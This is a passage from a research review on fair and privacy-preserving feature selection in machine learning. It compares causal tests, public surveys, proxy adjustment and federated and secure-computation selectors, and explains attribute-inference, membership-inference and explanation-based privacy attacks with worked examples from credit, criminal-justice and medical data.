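- sex → loan duration → repayment
- loan duration → monthly instalment → repayment
- sex → choice of card design
- race → postcode rating → repayment
- missed payments → repayment

Race and sex are sensitive, and loan duration is the only legitimate factor.

| Feature | Independent of race and sex? | Independent of repayment? | Result |
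|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | yes | not needed | keep |
| Monthly instalment | yes, once duration is known | not needed | keep |
| Card design | no, it reveals sex | yes, once the other kept features are known | keep |
| Postcode rating | no, it reveals race | no | drop |

Card design is safe in theory because an ideal model would ignore it, but real models may not. Galhotra and colleagues found that several features that the second test kept influenced their trained models' predictions. They present this as a benefit, but it also means information about the sensitive attribute may have reached the predictions.

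The tests do not detect mistakes in the list of legitimate factors. Suppose the lender adds the postcode rating to the list. The model can then use it freely, and any feature linked to race only through the postcode, such as distance to the nearest branch, passes the first test. Something similar happened with COMPAS, where the researchers listed prior convictions, age and the severity of the charge as legitimate. The predictions contained no measurable information about race beyond what those factors explained, but the factors themselves correlated with race, which made the trained classifier less fair.

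The method does not need the causal graph as an input, but it assumes that every causal link produces a detectable statistical dependence in the data. If race has a weak effect on recorded missed payments, a test on the 800 training records of the German credit data could miss the effect, and the method would then keep a proxy for race. The two yes-or-no questions violate the assumption completely. Each on its own is independent of the group, so the first test keeps both. A faster version of the method tests features in batches, but it splits any batch that fails and would also keep both questions.

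Testing features in batches reduces the false alarms that a long series of tests produces. On artificial data with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, testing one feature at a time wrongly dropped about 47 fair features, while testing in batches wrongly dropped fewer than five. On the German credit data, batches cut the number of tests from 525 to 81. The method can miss a fair feature that shares a cause with a legitimate factor, because no test on observed records alone identifies it.

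Within these limits, the method performed well. On German credit, with age as the sensitive attribute, the predictions' information about age beyond the legitimate factor was 0.002, compared with 0.018 for the recorded outcomes. Accuracy stayed between 0.73 and 0.76 as the researchers varied how strict the tests were. When they changed the strength of some causal links in the test data, their method still had no gap in error rates, while methods that modify the training data developed gaps of up to 15 percent.

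In Monjezi and colleagues' 2026 results on the Adult census data, the effect of dropping features depended on the causal direction between gender and occupation, which is a reason for caution. Galhotra and colleagues had listed occupation as a legitimate feature for the same data, so any effect of gender through occupation counts as fair in their analysis.

### Asking people which features are fair

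One way to decide what counts as legitimate is to ask the public. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) surveyed 200 US online workers on nine COMPAS features and another 200 on 30 features from New York police stops. For each feature, respondents answered three yes-or-no questions: whether it is fair to use the information, whether it is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair if it makes one group more likely than another to be falsely rated as high-risk.

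A subset's fairness score is the share of respondents who accept the use of every feature in it. If 180 of 200 people accept the use of missed payments, 120 accept the postcode rating and 110 accept both, adding the postcode rating lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.55. The selector searches for the most accurate subset above a minimum score.

Respondents accepted features directly related to the case, such as the current charge, more readily than a juvenile record, and they accepted race and sex least. Very conservative respondents rated features as fairer than very liberal respondents did, and were less troubled when a feature increased disparity. High fairness scores always came with some loss of accuracy. On COMPAS, accuracy rose sharply once the subset could include prior offences, and again when the limit on objections reached 55 percent of respondents and the selector added age.

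On both data sets, feature subsets that most people accepted also produced small gaps in error rates between white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the accepted features happened to carry little information about race, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere. In the German credit records, for example, people might well accept both marital status and loan purpose, which together can identify an applicant as a man.

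In a second survey, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) studied why people disagree (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*). They asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of question that COMPAS uses, this time for bail decisions. The table shows the non-neutral answers from the 196 online workers in the sample.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
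|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The other 380 respondents, chosen to resemble the US population, ranked the features similarly but agreed with each other less. People also rated each feature on eight properties, such as relevance, reliability and whether it results from a person's own choices. A single simple model predicted from these ratings whether someone would call a feature fair, with 88 percent accuracy for the online workers. So people seem to weigh the properties similarly and to disagree mostly about which properties each feature has.

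Disagreement was greatest over whether membership of a protected group causes a feature, with consensus below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. This is also a problem for causal selection, because a panel asked to list the legitimate factors would probably disagree about the same question.

Bail decisions also differ from credit decisions. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues helped 18 people without AI training write their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model based on the German credit data (*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 2026). Participants could use the study's tool to rule out a feature such as gender, or to require that being a foreign worker count for less than credit history. Their criteria varied, both for the features used and for the resulting decisions. Eighteen volunteers recruited through a university cannot show what borrowers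 in general would accept, but the variety suggests that a single list of approved features would leave many people dissatisfied.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) objects to this approach because a model could still use approved features unfairly. For instance, it could give an acceptable feature such as income much more weight for some applicants than for others.

*Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) builds the penalty into an automated search instead. Its selector maximises AUC minus a weight times unfairness, which was measured with six statistical metrics on four data sets. Although the title describes the selection as procedurally fair, the objective has the same form as the reward that penalises a gap directly, and its weight is just as hard to choose.

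### Altering a feature instead of dropping it

Dropping a proxy also discards any information it carries about risk. A lender could instead cap the recorded length of a credit history, so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) generalises this idea in a two-part framework.

The first step measures proxy capacity, meaning how far a feature reveals group membership. The method divides the feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the population, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches

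T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B sets how many times more common a region's values must be among group members than among everyone else. With B = 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would almost never flag a proxy for the smaller group.

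Examining the range of a feature's values that reveals the most about group membership catches proxies that averaging over all values hides. In one artificial test, 78 percent of the people in a narrow band of values belonged to a group that made up 20 percent of the population, but the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02.

The second step trains an adjuster, a model that uses each person's other features to calculate a correction to the flagged feature. Training minimises the highest group share plus a penalty, λ, on large corrections. The adjuster needs the sensitive attribute only during training.

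The main real-data test used 2018 census records from California to predict whether people earned over $50,000. People who gave their race as "some other race" were 11.7 percent of the population but 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. With B = 3, this difference was just enough to flag educational attainment as a proxy. Removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table compares removal, random noise, and a neural-network adjuster.

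| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | AUC gained over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The adjusted versions kept between 51 and 89 percent of what education added to the AUC, but the reduction in proxy capacity may be partly an illusion. The income model receives the adjusted feature along with all the other features the adjuster used to calculate the correction. Suppose someone's education is coded as 12 and the correction is +3. The model receives 15, but a flexible enough model could calculate the 3 from the other features and recover the 12. The inputs together therefore contain exactly as much information about race as before. A simple model might not be able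 to undo the correction, but the experiments report only proxy capacity and AUC, so they don't show whether the groups' predictions moved closer together.

Sharma acknowledges that the test checks features one at a time and that several together can still reveal a group. The result also depends heavily on B. With B = 19, the value used in the artificial tests, the threshold for this group would be about 72 percent, and education would pass easily.

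Lenders rarely know applicants' race and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates make proxies look weaker, so a region where 95 percent of people belong to a group might appear to have only 86 percent. Lowering the threshold can correct for this, unless the feature being tested was also used to make the estimate. The method therefore cannot reliably test a postcode rating if the lender used addresses to estimate race. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

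### Finding a replacement subset for an existing model

A lender with a working model may not want to repeat the whole selection. In *REFRESH*, Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023) look for a fairer subset close to the one already in use. They first group strongly correlated features and train one model on all the features. They then calculate SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features using Shapley's method. If an applicant's predicted risk of default is 30 percent and a group of location features accounts for 7 points of it, the estimated risk without that group is 23 percent.

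Repeating this for every applicant estimates, without retraining, the gap between groups if the model lacked each set of features. The method removes features whose absence should help and adds features whose absence should hurt. Grouping similar features matters because a model that has two near-copies of a feature may use only one. Subtracting the contribution of that one would exaggerate the effect of dropping it, since a retrained model would use the other instead.

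Sharma, Lecue and colleagues tested REFRESH on 307,511 Home Credit applications, starting from a model with 184 of 466 features. They trained models on 121 other subsets, a tiny fraction of those possible. One larger subset slightly improved both AUC and the demographic parity gap, while most of the fairer ones were somewhat less accurate. The size of the fairness improvement is unclear. The tables give a gap of −0.2689 when the method could remove at most five features and −0.0267 when it could remove 50, with AUC falling from 0.796 to 0.788. That would be a tenfold reduction in the gap, but the text describes the gain in fairness as apparently marginal, so the first figure is probably a misprint for −0.02689.

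An outside party can hold the sensitive data and return only a fairness score for each group of features, so the lender's developers never see applicants' race or sex. The method relies on an approximation that gets worse when features do not fall into separate correlated groups, and it is not guaranteed to find the best subset.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Needs the sensitive attribute? | Handles combinations of features? | Guarantee about final decisions |
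|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and discrimination scores (Khodadadian and colleagues) | yes | partly, by averaging over them | none |
| Causal tests (Galhotra and colleagues) | yes | only if every link is detectable | fair by its own definition, for an ideal model and a correct list |
| Public approval (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) | no | no, people judge features singly | none |
| Penalised search (Belitz and colleagues) | yes, to measure group gaps | yes, it scores whole subsets | none on new data |
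| Altered features (Sharma) | for testing and training only | no | none |
| REFRESH (Sharma, Lecue and colleagues) | yes, but an outside party can hold it | partly, through correlated groups | none, but it measures the gap after retraining |

The methods can also give opposite results for the same feature. In the COMPAS data, prior offences had the second-highest discrimination value in Khodadadian and colleagues' analysis. Galhotra and colleagues listed prior convictions as legitimate, and 94 percent of the online workers thought it fair to use a defendant's own criminal history. The fairest model produced with REFRESH used only prior offences. These results are compatible because a feature can be closely tied to race, acceptable to most people, and less harmful alone than combined with others. But if heavier policing has inflated some people's records, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues argue,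 public approval does not correct that error.

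## What can selected features reveal about the people in the data?

The methods described so far evaluate a feature by its effect on decisions, but a feature can also expose the person it describes, even if every decision is fair. Someone may infer a removed attribute from the features that remain, or use the selected subset to infer whose records the selector learned from. When a system picks questions for each person, the list of questions can reveal the answers, and an explanation of a decision can reveal the features used to make it.

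No published study appears to have attacked a reinforcement-learning selector in any of these ways. The evidence comes from ordinary predictive models, published genetic statistics, a rule-based questionnaire and some theory about selection in general.

### Guessing an attribute that the selector removed

If a hospital deletes ethnicity from its records, anyone who has the other features and a sample of complete records from similar people can train a model to predict it. Statisticians routinely do this with missing data and call it imputation. Imputation doesn't require access to the hospital's own predictive model.

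In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much an attacker gains from also having the trained model. They trained neural networks on Texas hospital records and US census records. The attacker knew all of a person's attributes except one sensitive one.

The results are easy to misread without a baseline. About 72 percent of the Texas patients were not Hispanic, so always guessing "not Hispanic" would be right about 72 percent of the time. Three attacks that used the model's outputs were right only 58 to 64 percent of the time. Imputation matched the baseline, and the best attack reached 74 percent.

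Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attacker can infer the rarer value of an attribute, which is often the sensitive one. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had the attacker pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 patients in the training data. Random picks would include 28 Hispanic patients. The table shows how many of the attacker's picks were correct. An attacker with black-box access can submit queries and read the outputs, and one with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal workings.

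| Complete records the attacker already has | Imputation, no model | With black-box access | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An attacker with only 50 records did twice as well with white-box access to the model as without it, while one with plenty of data gained almost nothing from the model. These models used ethnicity as an input, so the white-box results may not apply to a model whose selector dropped it. The imputation results still apply, because they rely only on the other features. In the census data, imputation from 5,000 records correctly picked 91 Asian people out of 100, although only 6 percent of the population was Asian. Country of origin was among the remaining features, which probably helped.

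The baseline also matters for choosing a remedy. Jayaraman and Evans found that most of the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data, because the attacks exploited patterns in the population. Refusing to contribute a record would therefore give a patient little protection. Removing the most exposed records and retraining the model also did little to reduce the risk.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a privacy breach. Some regard learning about a population as ordinary science. Others, including the computer scientist Graham Cormode, count it as a breach if a model helps someone infer personal facts about people more accurately, even people who were not in the training data. The second view accounts for the harm better, since a patient whose employer guesses a diagnosis is exposed whether or not the patient's records were used to train the model.

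Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that averages over a whole data set hide groups for whom attacks work very well. They varied the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the outcome the model predicts. Two attacks that needed no sample of complete records became more accurate as the correlation increased. Imputation was less accurate than these attacks when the attacker's sample lacked the strong correlation in the training data. Strengthening the correlation among women and weakening it among men shifted the risk towards women.

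This could be a problem for feature selection, because selectors tend to keep features strongly related to the outcome. If a selector keeps a sensitive attribute for that reason, the model may be especially likely to expose it. Kabir and colleagues did not test selectors, so this is only an inference.

### Whose records did the selector learn from?

A selector chooses features based on people's records, so adding one record can change which features it chooses. Suppose a hospital has 60 patients with a rare disease, and its selector can keep only one of two blood tests, A and B. It keeps the test that classifies more patients correctly, or test A if the two tie.

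| Patients in the data | Test A correct | Test B correct | Selector keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 45 | A |
| The same 60 and one more | 45 | 46 | B |

Anyone who knew the first 60 records could tell from the choice of test B that the 61st patient was included, and therefore has the disease, but few outsiders know that much. Suppose instead that an outsider knows only the 61st patient's results, and that the two tests are equally good in general but disagree about 20 of the other patients. The selector then has a 41 percent chance of keeping test B if the 61st patient is not in the data, and a 59 percent chance if they are. An outsider who started with a 50 percent estimate that the patient was in the data would raise it to 59 percent on seeing test B. If the tests disagreed about 2,000 patients, the two chances would be 49 and 51 percent, and the outsider would learn almost nothing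 from the choice.

Near-ties are probably common in medicine, where many tests measure related things. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that the lasso tends to keep only one feature from a highly correlated group, chosen more or less at random. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) points out that adding a single record can change every feature's information gain, a common filter score.

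The leak can be much larger when a selector keeps many features from a very large number of candidates. Suppose a study of 100 patients covers 100,000 unrelated genetic traits, each present in half the population. By chance alone, about 2,800 of them will appear in at least 60 of the patients. A selector looking for unusually common traits keeps 2,000 of these. Someone outside the study would have about 1,000 of the selected traits, give or take about 22. The patients in the study have at least 1,200 on average, because the selector chose traits that were common among them. Anyone with the list and a person's genome could therefore tell whether that person took part. With only ten selected traits, an outsider would have about five and a patient about six, a difference too small to be much use.

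Steinke and Ullman (2017), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection*, use essentially this comparison in a proof about selection, but they do not try it on real records. The closest measurement is by Ghasemian, Gerido and Ayday (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Risks in Genomic Data Sharing*. They took 100 people from openSNP, a public collection of genetic data, and ranked genetic variants by how strongly they were linked to a condition among those people. They assumed that the study published how common each top-ranked variant was among its participants. The attack wrongly flagged 5 percent of people outside the study as participants.

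| Variants published | Participants correctly identified |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 59% |
| 28,000 | 59% |

The collection has 942 people, so with ten variants the attack would flag 15 participants and about 42 others. With 5,000 variants it would flag 59 participants and again about 42 others. But the attack works just as well in the last row, which involves almost no selection because the data contain only about 28,000 variants. Most of the leak must therefore come from the published frequencies, not the choice of variants.

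No one has measured how much the choice of features alone reveals in practice for reinforcement-learning selectors, or apparently for any other kind. An agent's training log could reveal more than its final subset, because it records the accuracy of thousands of subsets on the same patients. But the agent's random actions during training can change its final subset, which would partly hide the effect of any one record.

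Leaving someone's records out of the final model's training data may not protect them either. *CoLA* (2026) studies methods that select training records instead of features, and it treats people as exposed even if the selector considered their records and then discarded them. A hospital that chooses features using old patients' records and trains the model on new ones has a similar problem, because the old records still influenced which features were chosen.

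### Questions that give away earlier answers

A system that chooses which questions to ask each person creates a different record, the sequence of questions. Suppose a clinic's intake system asks in question 3 whether the patient has HIV. It asks question 7, about HIV medication, if and only if the patient says yes. The clinic keeps the answers confidential but lets its software supplier see a log of question numbers. If a patient's log reads 1, 3, 7, 9, the supplier knows that the patient has HIV, and if it reads 1, 3, 9, that the patient said no.

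A learned policy would probably follow a looser pattern. Suppose 2 percent of patients have HIV, and the system asks question 7 of 90 percent of them and 5 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 18 with HIV and 49 without it get the question. Someone who sees question 7 in a patient's log can then infer a 27 percent chance that the patient has HIV, up from 2 percent.

The clinic could hide the pattern by asking question 7 of more patients without HIV. If half of them got the question, its presence in the log would imply only a 3.5 percent chance of HIV. But 441 more patients in every thousand would have to answer it unnecessarily. *Private Sequential Learning* (2018) studies this trade-off in theory. Tailoring each question to earlier answers reduces the number of questions needed, but it also makes it easier for anyone who sees the questions to infer those answers.

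*Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes this kind of leak in a popular online tax service that encrypted its traffic. Encryption hid the contents of each page but not its size, so an eavesdropper could tell which pages a user had loaded. When a user tried to deduct student-loan interest, the service asked how much they had paid only if their income was low enough. An eavesdropper who detected the extra page could infer that the user's income was no higher than $145,000.

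For seven of the nine tax credits and deductions that the researchers listed, people who qualified went through a different number of pages than people who did not. Each had its own income limits, so an eavesdropper could combine several to narrow down a user's income. Making every page the same size would not have solved the problem, because the page counts would still have differed.

That service followed fixed rules, and the study is 16 years old. There seems to be no equivalent measurement for a system that has learned which questions to ask, with or without reinforcement learning. Someone can also obtain the log without eavesdropping. For example, an insurer that receives a bill for an unusual follow-up test may be able to guess the result of the first test.

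### Explanations and reasons for refusal

A prediction alone can reveal something about the features behind it. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes. They showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and basic background could use such a model to guess the patient's genetic markers, which they called model inversion. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) credits 2014 research on model inversion with the first comparison between people inside and outside the training data. Jayaraman and Evans later used stronger baselines and found that attacks based only on a model's outputs rarely beat imputation.

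Explanations can reveal much more than predictions. Many systems explain a decision by giving each feature's Shapley value. In a simple linear model, this is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose each late payment adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score, and the average applicant has 1.5 late payments. If an applicant's Shapley value for late payments is 10 points, they have 10/4 + 1.5 = 4 late payments.

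The review *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) describes a proof that exact Shapley values can reveal the inputs of a linear regression without error. With more complex models, the attacker gets only estimates. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) demonstrated such attacks on three leading commercial machine-learning platforms. According to the review, neural networks were generally the most vulnerable in those experiments, and the attack recovered the most important features most reliably. The attack also worked on people whose records were not in the training data, so preventing a model from memorising its training data would not stop it.

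Feature selection might make this worse. A model with ten inputs usually relies more on each of them than a model with 150 does, and the selector has kept the ten that matter most. No one seems to have tested whether shorter feature lists make explanations more revealing.

A lender's written reason for refusing credit, such as "too many late payments", is less precise than a Shapley value because it gives no number. But a reason such as unpaid medical debt is sensitive even without a number, and a partner or employer who sees the letter learns about the debt. The applicant usually knows about it already, so the harm depends mostly on who else reads the explanation.

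### Do fewer features mean more privacy?

European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A selector that cuts a lender's features from 150 to ten seems to do that. If the lender never collects the other 140, nobody can steal them from its files.

Often a decision needs very little information. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, developed a per-person acquisition method that stops once the remaining sensitive features are unlikely to change the model's prediction. It does not use reinforcement learning. In their example, a lender approves an applicant if

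job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income

is at least zero, where each feature has a value between −1 and 1. The lender already knows the applicant's job. Someone with a job value of 1 gets approval without answering any questions, because the worst possible location and income would still leave a score of zero. Someone with a job value of −0.9 might get either decision. If their location value turns out to be 1, the score cannot rise above −0.9, so the lender can refuse without asking about income.

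On one set of bank records with seven sensitive features, most people needed to reveal fewer than two for a confident prediction. Across several data sets, people could sometimes withhold 90 percent of their sensitive features with little or no loss of accuracy.

But Tran and Fioretto measure leakage by counting the features that people disclose, and they don't test what an attacker could infer from them. This matters because their own method chooses the next question by using the answers so far to estimate the probability of every possible answer to the remaining questions. Even if the lender in the example never asks about income, its system has already estimated it.

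Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested privacy more directly in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*. They deleted individual entries from training data, so they could remove one customer's income and keep another's. On bank marketing records, keeping 18.75 percent of the entries reduced accuracy by only 2 percent. When they ran the same algorithm five times, deleting three-quarters of the entries each time, any two runs shared at most about a quarter of their kept entries. So there may be no single set of "necessary" data, and two sets equally useful for prediction can carry different privacy risks.

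They then simulated a data breach. In one attack, someone with a full copy of the original records tried to match them to the reduced ones. Selecting features did not effectively reduce this risk on any data set, because some of the remaining features could still single people out. Deleting whole records at random worked better, since a deleted record cannot be matched. In another attack, imputation recovered a considerable share of the deleted values even from the smallest data sets.

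A single feature can identify someone. If the birth dates of 5,000 patients are spread evenly over 80 years, about 84 percent of the patients have a birth date that no other patient shares. Recording only the year would leave each patient in a group of about 62. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that feature selection, by contrast, keeps the selected features in full detail, and that any privacy benefit is a side effect of the search for good predictions.

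Using fewer features helps against some attacks, but the benefit depends on what the attacker already knows and is trying to learn. In Ghasemian and colleagues' experiment, publishing ten variants instead of 5,000 reduced the share of participants identified from 59 to 15 percent.

The redundancy penalty in the standard reward may also lead a reinforcement-learning agent to drop features that are easy to reconstruct from the ones it keeps. For example, the agent might keep height and body mass index and drop weight. A patient with an index of 31 and a height of 1.70 metres weighs 31 × 1.70², or about 90 kilograms, so removing the weight feature does not hide the patient's weight.

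Ganesh and colleagues got better results by giving each feature a privacy score and deleting more entries from the riskiest features. They targeted features with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, to prevent re-identification. On a set of handwritten digits, this cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. To prevent reconstruction, they targeted features that correlated strongly with others, but this helped less. A designer could subtract similar scores from a reinforcement-learning agent's reward, but Ganesh and colleagues did not test this.

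## Does federated feature selection protect patients and borrowers?

Even with a shorter feature list, someone still has to store the records. The simplest way for several hospitals to train a model together is to copy all their records into one database, which a thief or a curious employee could read. Federated learning avoids this copying. A server sends the same starting model to several hospitals or banks, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own records and returns the adjusted weights. The server averages these, usually in proportion to each client's number of records, and sends the result back for another round. If a hospital with 9,000 patients returns a weight of 0.40 for blood pressure and one with 1,000 patients returns 0.90, the shared model's weight is 0.45.

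Joint training can also improve predictions. The review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* lists a heart-failure study of 23 medical institutes in which models trained at single institutes had an average AUC of 0.617. The federated model reached 0.736, about the same as a model trained on all the records in one place.

*Permutation-Invariant Representation Learning for Robust and Privacy-Preserving Feature Selection* (Liu, Zhe and colleagues, 2025) describes FedCAPS, a system that combines a reinforcement-learning selector with federated learning. Sanyasipura Nagaraju's survey proposed federated learning as the privacy remedy. The rest of the evidence here concerns simpler selectors, general theory, or predictive models.

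### How FedCAPS chooses a subset

Each client first runs a reinforcement-learning selector, with one agent per feature, on its own records. The client lists the feature subsets the agents tried and how well a model performed with each. One entry might be "features 3, 17 and 42: 0.81". The client sends the server this list but not the records.

The server trains two neural networks on the combined lists. An encoder turns each subset into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents it, and a decoder turns the embedding back into a subset. The encoder ignores the order of the features, since features 3, 17, 42 and features 42, 3, 17 are the same subset. Embeddings vary smoothly, so a search can adjust them a little at a time instead of jumping from one subset to another.

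A second agent, on the server, does this search. It starts from the 25 best entries and adjusts their embeddings, and the decoder converts the results into candidate subsets. The agent's reward combines better predictions with a preference for fewer features. Having the clients score every candidate would take a lot of communication, so a critic network estimates most of the scores and the clients check some of them periodically. The system finally keeps the subset f that maximises

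Σ W_c × M_c(f),

where M_c(f) is a model's performance with subset f on client c's records, and W_c is that client's share of all the records.

Liu, Zhe and colleagues tested FedCAPS on 14 public data sets, with three clients for each. The table gives the F1 score, multiplied by 100, for the three sets closest to lending and medicine. The last column shows the score for the same method when all the records are held in one place.

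| Data set | Records | All features, pooled | Best federated rival | FedCAPS | Same method, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,001 | 64.9 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Credit default | 30,000 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| Heart scans | 267 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 89.7 |

FedCAPS had the best overall score on 13 of the 14 data sets, and keeping the records apart reduced its accuracy only slightly. But the four methods it was compared with train a shared model and aren't designed to select features. Some of its lead may therefore come simply from selecting features, which a much simpler federated selector could also do. The lead also disappeared on the German credit data when Liu, Zhe and colleagues averaged the three clients' own results. FedCAPS scored 79.3 there, and the other methods scored between 79.0 and 79.5.

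### What stays at the hospital and what leaves

One benefit of FedCAPS is that neither a thief who breaks into its server nor an employee of the company that runs it would find patient records there. But the lists of feature subsets and scores leave the hospital, and every score depends on the hospital's patients. Liu, Zhe and colleagues describe this as privacy-preserving because the raw data stay at the hospital. They give no formal guarantee that limits what the lists reveal, and they did not try to attack their own system.

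Even the selection of a single blood test can give some evidence of whether a patient was in the data. A FedCAPS client sends many scored subsets, and could easily have sent hundreds in the experiments, where the first selector ran for 300 rounds.

Exact scores are especially revealing if a hospital updates them. Suppose a hospital tests a subset of features on 100 patients and reports an accuracy of 85.00 percent. It then adds one patient and reports 85.15 percent, which means 86 correct out of 101. If the model's other predictions stayed the same, it must have been right about the new patient. Anyone who knows what the model predicts for that patient can then work out the diagnosis. Rounding the scores would make this harder but not impossible.

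*Semi-Supervised Federated Multi-Label Feature Selection with Fuzzy Information Measures* (Mahanipour and Khamfroush, 2025) describes another federated selector, in which the clients send the server similarity matrices. In work on fuzzy information measures, such a matrix usually records how alike each pair of people is on a feature. If the clients send matrices of that kind, whoever runs the server could use one patient's age to work out a good deal about the other patients' ages.

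### The small hospital can lose

FedCAPS weights each client by its number of records, which has a predictable effect on small clients.

| | Large hospital (9,000 patients) | Small hospital (1,000 patients) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| Subset 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.818 |

The server picks subset 1. If the scores are accuracies, subset 2 would have given 270 fewer correct predictions at the large hospital and 200 more at the small one. The server would pick subset 2 only if the small hospital had more than 1,350 patients, or about 13 percent of the total. If the small hospital mainly serves a minority community, the weighting also disadvantages that group, even though no one has used a sensitive attribute.

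Liu, Zhe and colleagues defend the weighting by pointing out that scores from small samples are noisy. But with 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 0.60 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so noise almost certainly does not explain the 20-point difference between subsets here. Their argument is stronger for a clinic with 30 patients, where the standard error would be about 9 points.

*Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score* combines emergency-department scores from several hospitals using weights that grow with the cube of each hospital's sample size. If two hospitals had equal AUCs, one with nine times the other's sample size would count 729 times as much.

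A project that predicts death within a year of bowel-cancer surgery from Danish and Norwegian registries may be a mild case of this. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues report that the shared model had an AUC of 0.791 for Norwegian patients, while a model trained only on Norwegian records had 0.802. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it could easily be chance. For Danish patients, the shared model performed almost the same as one trained only on Danish records.

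*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the trade-offs of federated learning. One remedy is to require a minimum score at every client, which would rule out subset 1 if the minimum were 0.70. Another is to allow clients to use different models. *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data* (Manjah, Remacle and colleagues) describes a system that lets each hospital keep its own features and model structure while sharing part of the training. In one test, the worst-off client scored 0.717 when it trained alone, 0.757 with ordinary averaging, and 0.822 when each client kept part of the model local. The paper's tests used artificial records and a single hospital database divided into simulated clients.

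### Selecting features without seeing the data

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. *Privacy-Preserving Feature Selection with Secure Multiparty Computation* (Li, Dowsley and De Cock, 2021) introduces a version for feature selection that uses a filter rather than reinforcement learning.

Each hospital splits every number in its records into three random shares and gives two of them to each of three servers. The shares add up to the original number, with sums wrapping round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. With a limit of 100, the number 7 could become 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, or 7 once the hundreds are dropped. The shares 52 and 81 reveal nothing about the original number, because the missing share could make the total anything from 0 to 99.

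To add two secret numbers, the servers simply add their shares. Multiplying and comparing also work, but the servers have to exchange messages, which takes time. With these operations, they select k features in four steps:

1. For each feature, calculate the average and split the patients into those above it and the rest.
2. Score the feature by how mixed the outcomes are on each side of the split.
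3. Find the feature with the lowest score, replace its score with a very high one so that it cannot win again, and repeat until there are k winners.
4. Multiply the data by a table of zeros and ones that marks the winners, which leaves only their columns.

The score in step 2 is the Gini impurity. For each side of the split, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared proportions of each outcome. Suppose 50 loan applicants have more late payments than average and 30 of them default, while only 5 of the other 50 do. The impurity is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48 on the first side and 1 − (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18 on the second, for an average of 0.33. Without the split it would be about 0.46, so late payments help predict default. Splitting at the average is a shortcut, since finding the best split would require sorting the values, which is slow on secret shares.

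The servers perform every step on secret shares, so no server can see the data, the scores or which features were selected. Some earlier protocols revealed the selected features to every participant. Protecting against a server that departs from the agreed steps takes extra checks. The table shows the running times on three data sets.

| Records | Features | Kept | Servers follow the rules | One of three may cheat | One of four may cheat |
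|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 632 | 120 | 12 | 50 seconds | 163 seconds | 79 seconds |
| 126 | 310 | 103 | 60 seconds | 254 seconds | 89 seconds |
| 8,378 | 122 | 67 | 949 seconds | 3,634 seconds | 1,435 seconds |

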